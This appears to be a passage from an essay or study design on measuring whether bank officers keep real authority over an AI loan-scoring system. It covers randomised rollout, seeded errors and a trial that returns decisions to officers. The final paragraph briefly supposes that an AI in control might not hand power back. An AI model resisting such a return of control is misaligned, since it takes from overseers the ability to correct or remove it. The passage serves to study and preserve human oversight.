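Branches that volunteer to use AI first may have keener managers or simpler loans, so the bank has to choose the order at random. Paravisini and Schoar chose the pilot branches and the dates themselves for this reason. They also found that by the fourth month committees had got better at deciding applications without a score, perhaps because they had learned how the score worked. Officers who alternate between files with and without AI may learn in the same way, which would make the AI's effect look smaller than it is. Comparing branches that have the AI with branches that don't yet have it avoids most of this bias.

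The AI will probably change during a 30-month study. If every branch gets a new version on the same day, the bank can't separate its effect from the season's. The bank could randomly choose which branches upgrade first, and run a fixed set of old files through each version to measure its accuracy. Staggering the upgrades would also test Huang and Vishnoi's prediction that a better AI can make some officers lose skill they would otherwise have kept.

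Officers who know someone is watching may check harder. The bank should tell them it seeds errors, without saying when, and promise not to use the results against individuals. At BancaMia the research assistant sat in on all three groups, so being observed cannot easily explain the differences between them, though it may have made every committee more careful. A long study also helps, because few people will keep up the extra care for two years.

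Seeded errors could also hurt clients. The safest method is to put altered copies of closed applications in the officers' queue, so that no applicant is waiting for the answer. But an officer who rings the client to check a figure, as a careful officer should, will discover that the application is closed. The bank therefore has to seed errors in some live files too, and have a separate team restore the AI's original output before any decision to lend or refuse takes effect. The team must also keep seeded files out of records that might be used to train the AI or its successors.

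### Can people take the decisions back?

None of these measurements shows by itself that people have lost authority for good. Even if the AI approves loans under €10,000 alone by month 24 and officers accept nearly all its other recommendations, the bank may still be able to reverse this delegation whenever it likes. The direct way to test this is to return the decisions to the officers.

For months 25 to 30, the bank chooses ten branches at random. In five of them, officers decide every loan while the AI still runs but nobody sees its recommendations. In the other five, officers regain the final say over small loans but still see what the AI recommends. The remaining ten branches carry on as before. If officers in the second group go back to approving every AI recommendation, restoring their formal decision right has given them little real authority.

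The bank should define success in advance, for example as accuracy within five percentage points of its level in months 1 to 3 and waiting times no more than twice as long. It also has to record what the return required, such as extra staff, retraining or data that the branches no longer received. Moon and Boudreaux list human expertise, institutional knowledge and the means for people to deliberate as conditions for reversing course. The ICO suggests that organisations keep a manual or partly manual process as a fallback and agree how long it would have to replace the AI.

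The speed of recovery helps to identify the cause. Officers who had only stopped checking should recover within weeks. Lost skill would take longer to return. At Caosun and Aral's illustrative rate, six months of practice would restore only about 14 percent of it. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, shared knowledge may never return. After six months the bank could hardly tell very slow recovery from none, so a failed trial would be evidence of a lasting loss but not proof of a permanent one. A successful trial would be more conclusive, but only for that class of decisions and the bank's current staff. The bank would have to repeat the trial every year or two as experienced officers leave.

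The trial tests two of Boudreaux's three reasons why people might be unable to go back: lost skill and the cost of removing the AI. It cannot test the third, that an AI in control might not hand power back, because head office is still in charge and orders the trial. It can show how well that order works. If the switch-off takes three weeks because the payment system accepts only applications that the AI has scored, head office has less control over the AI than its rulebook suggests.
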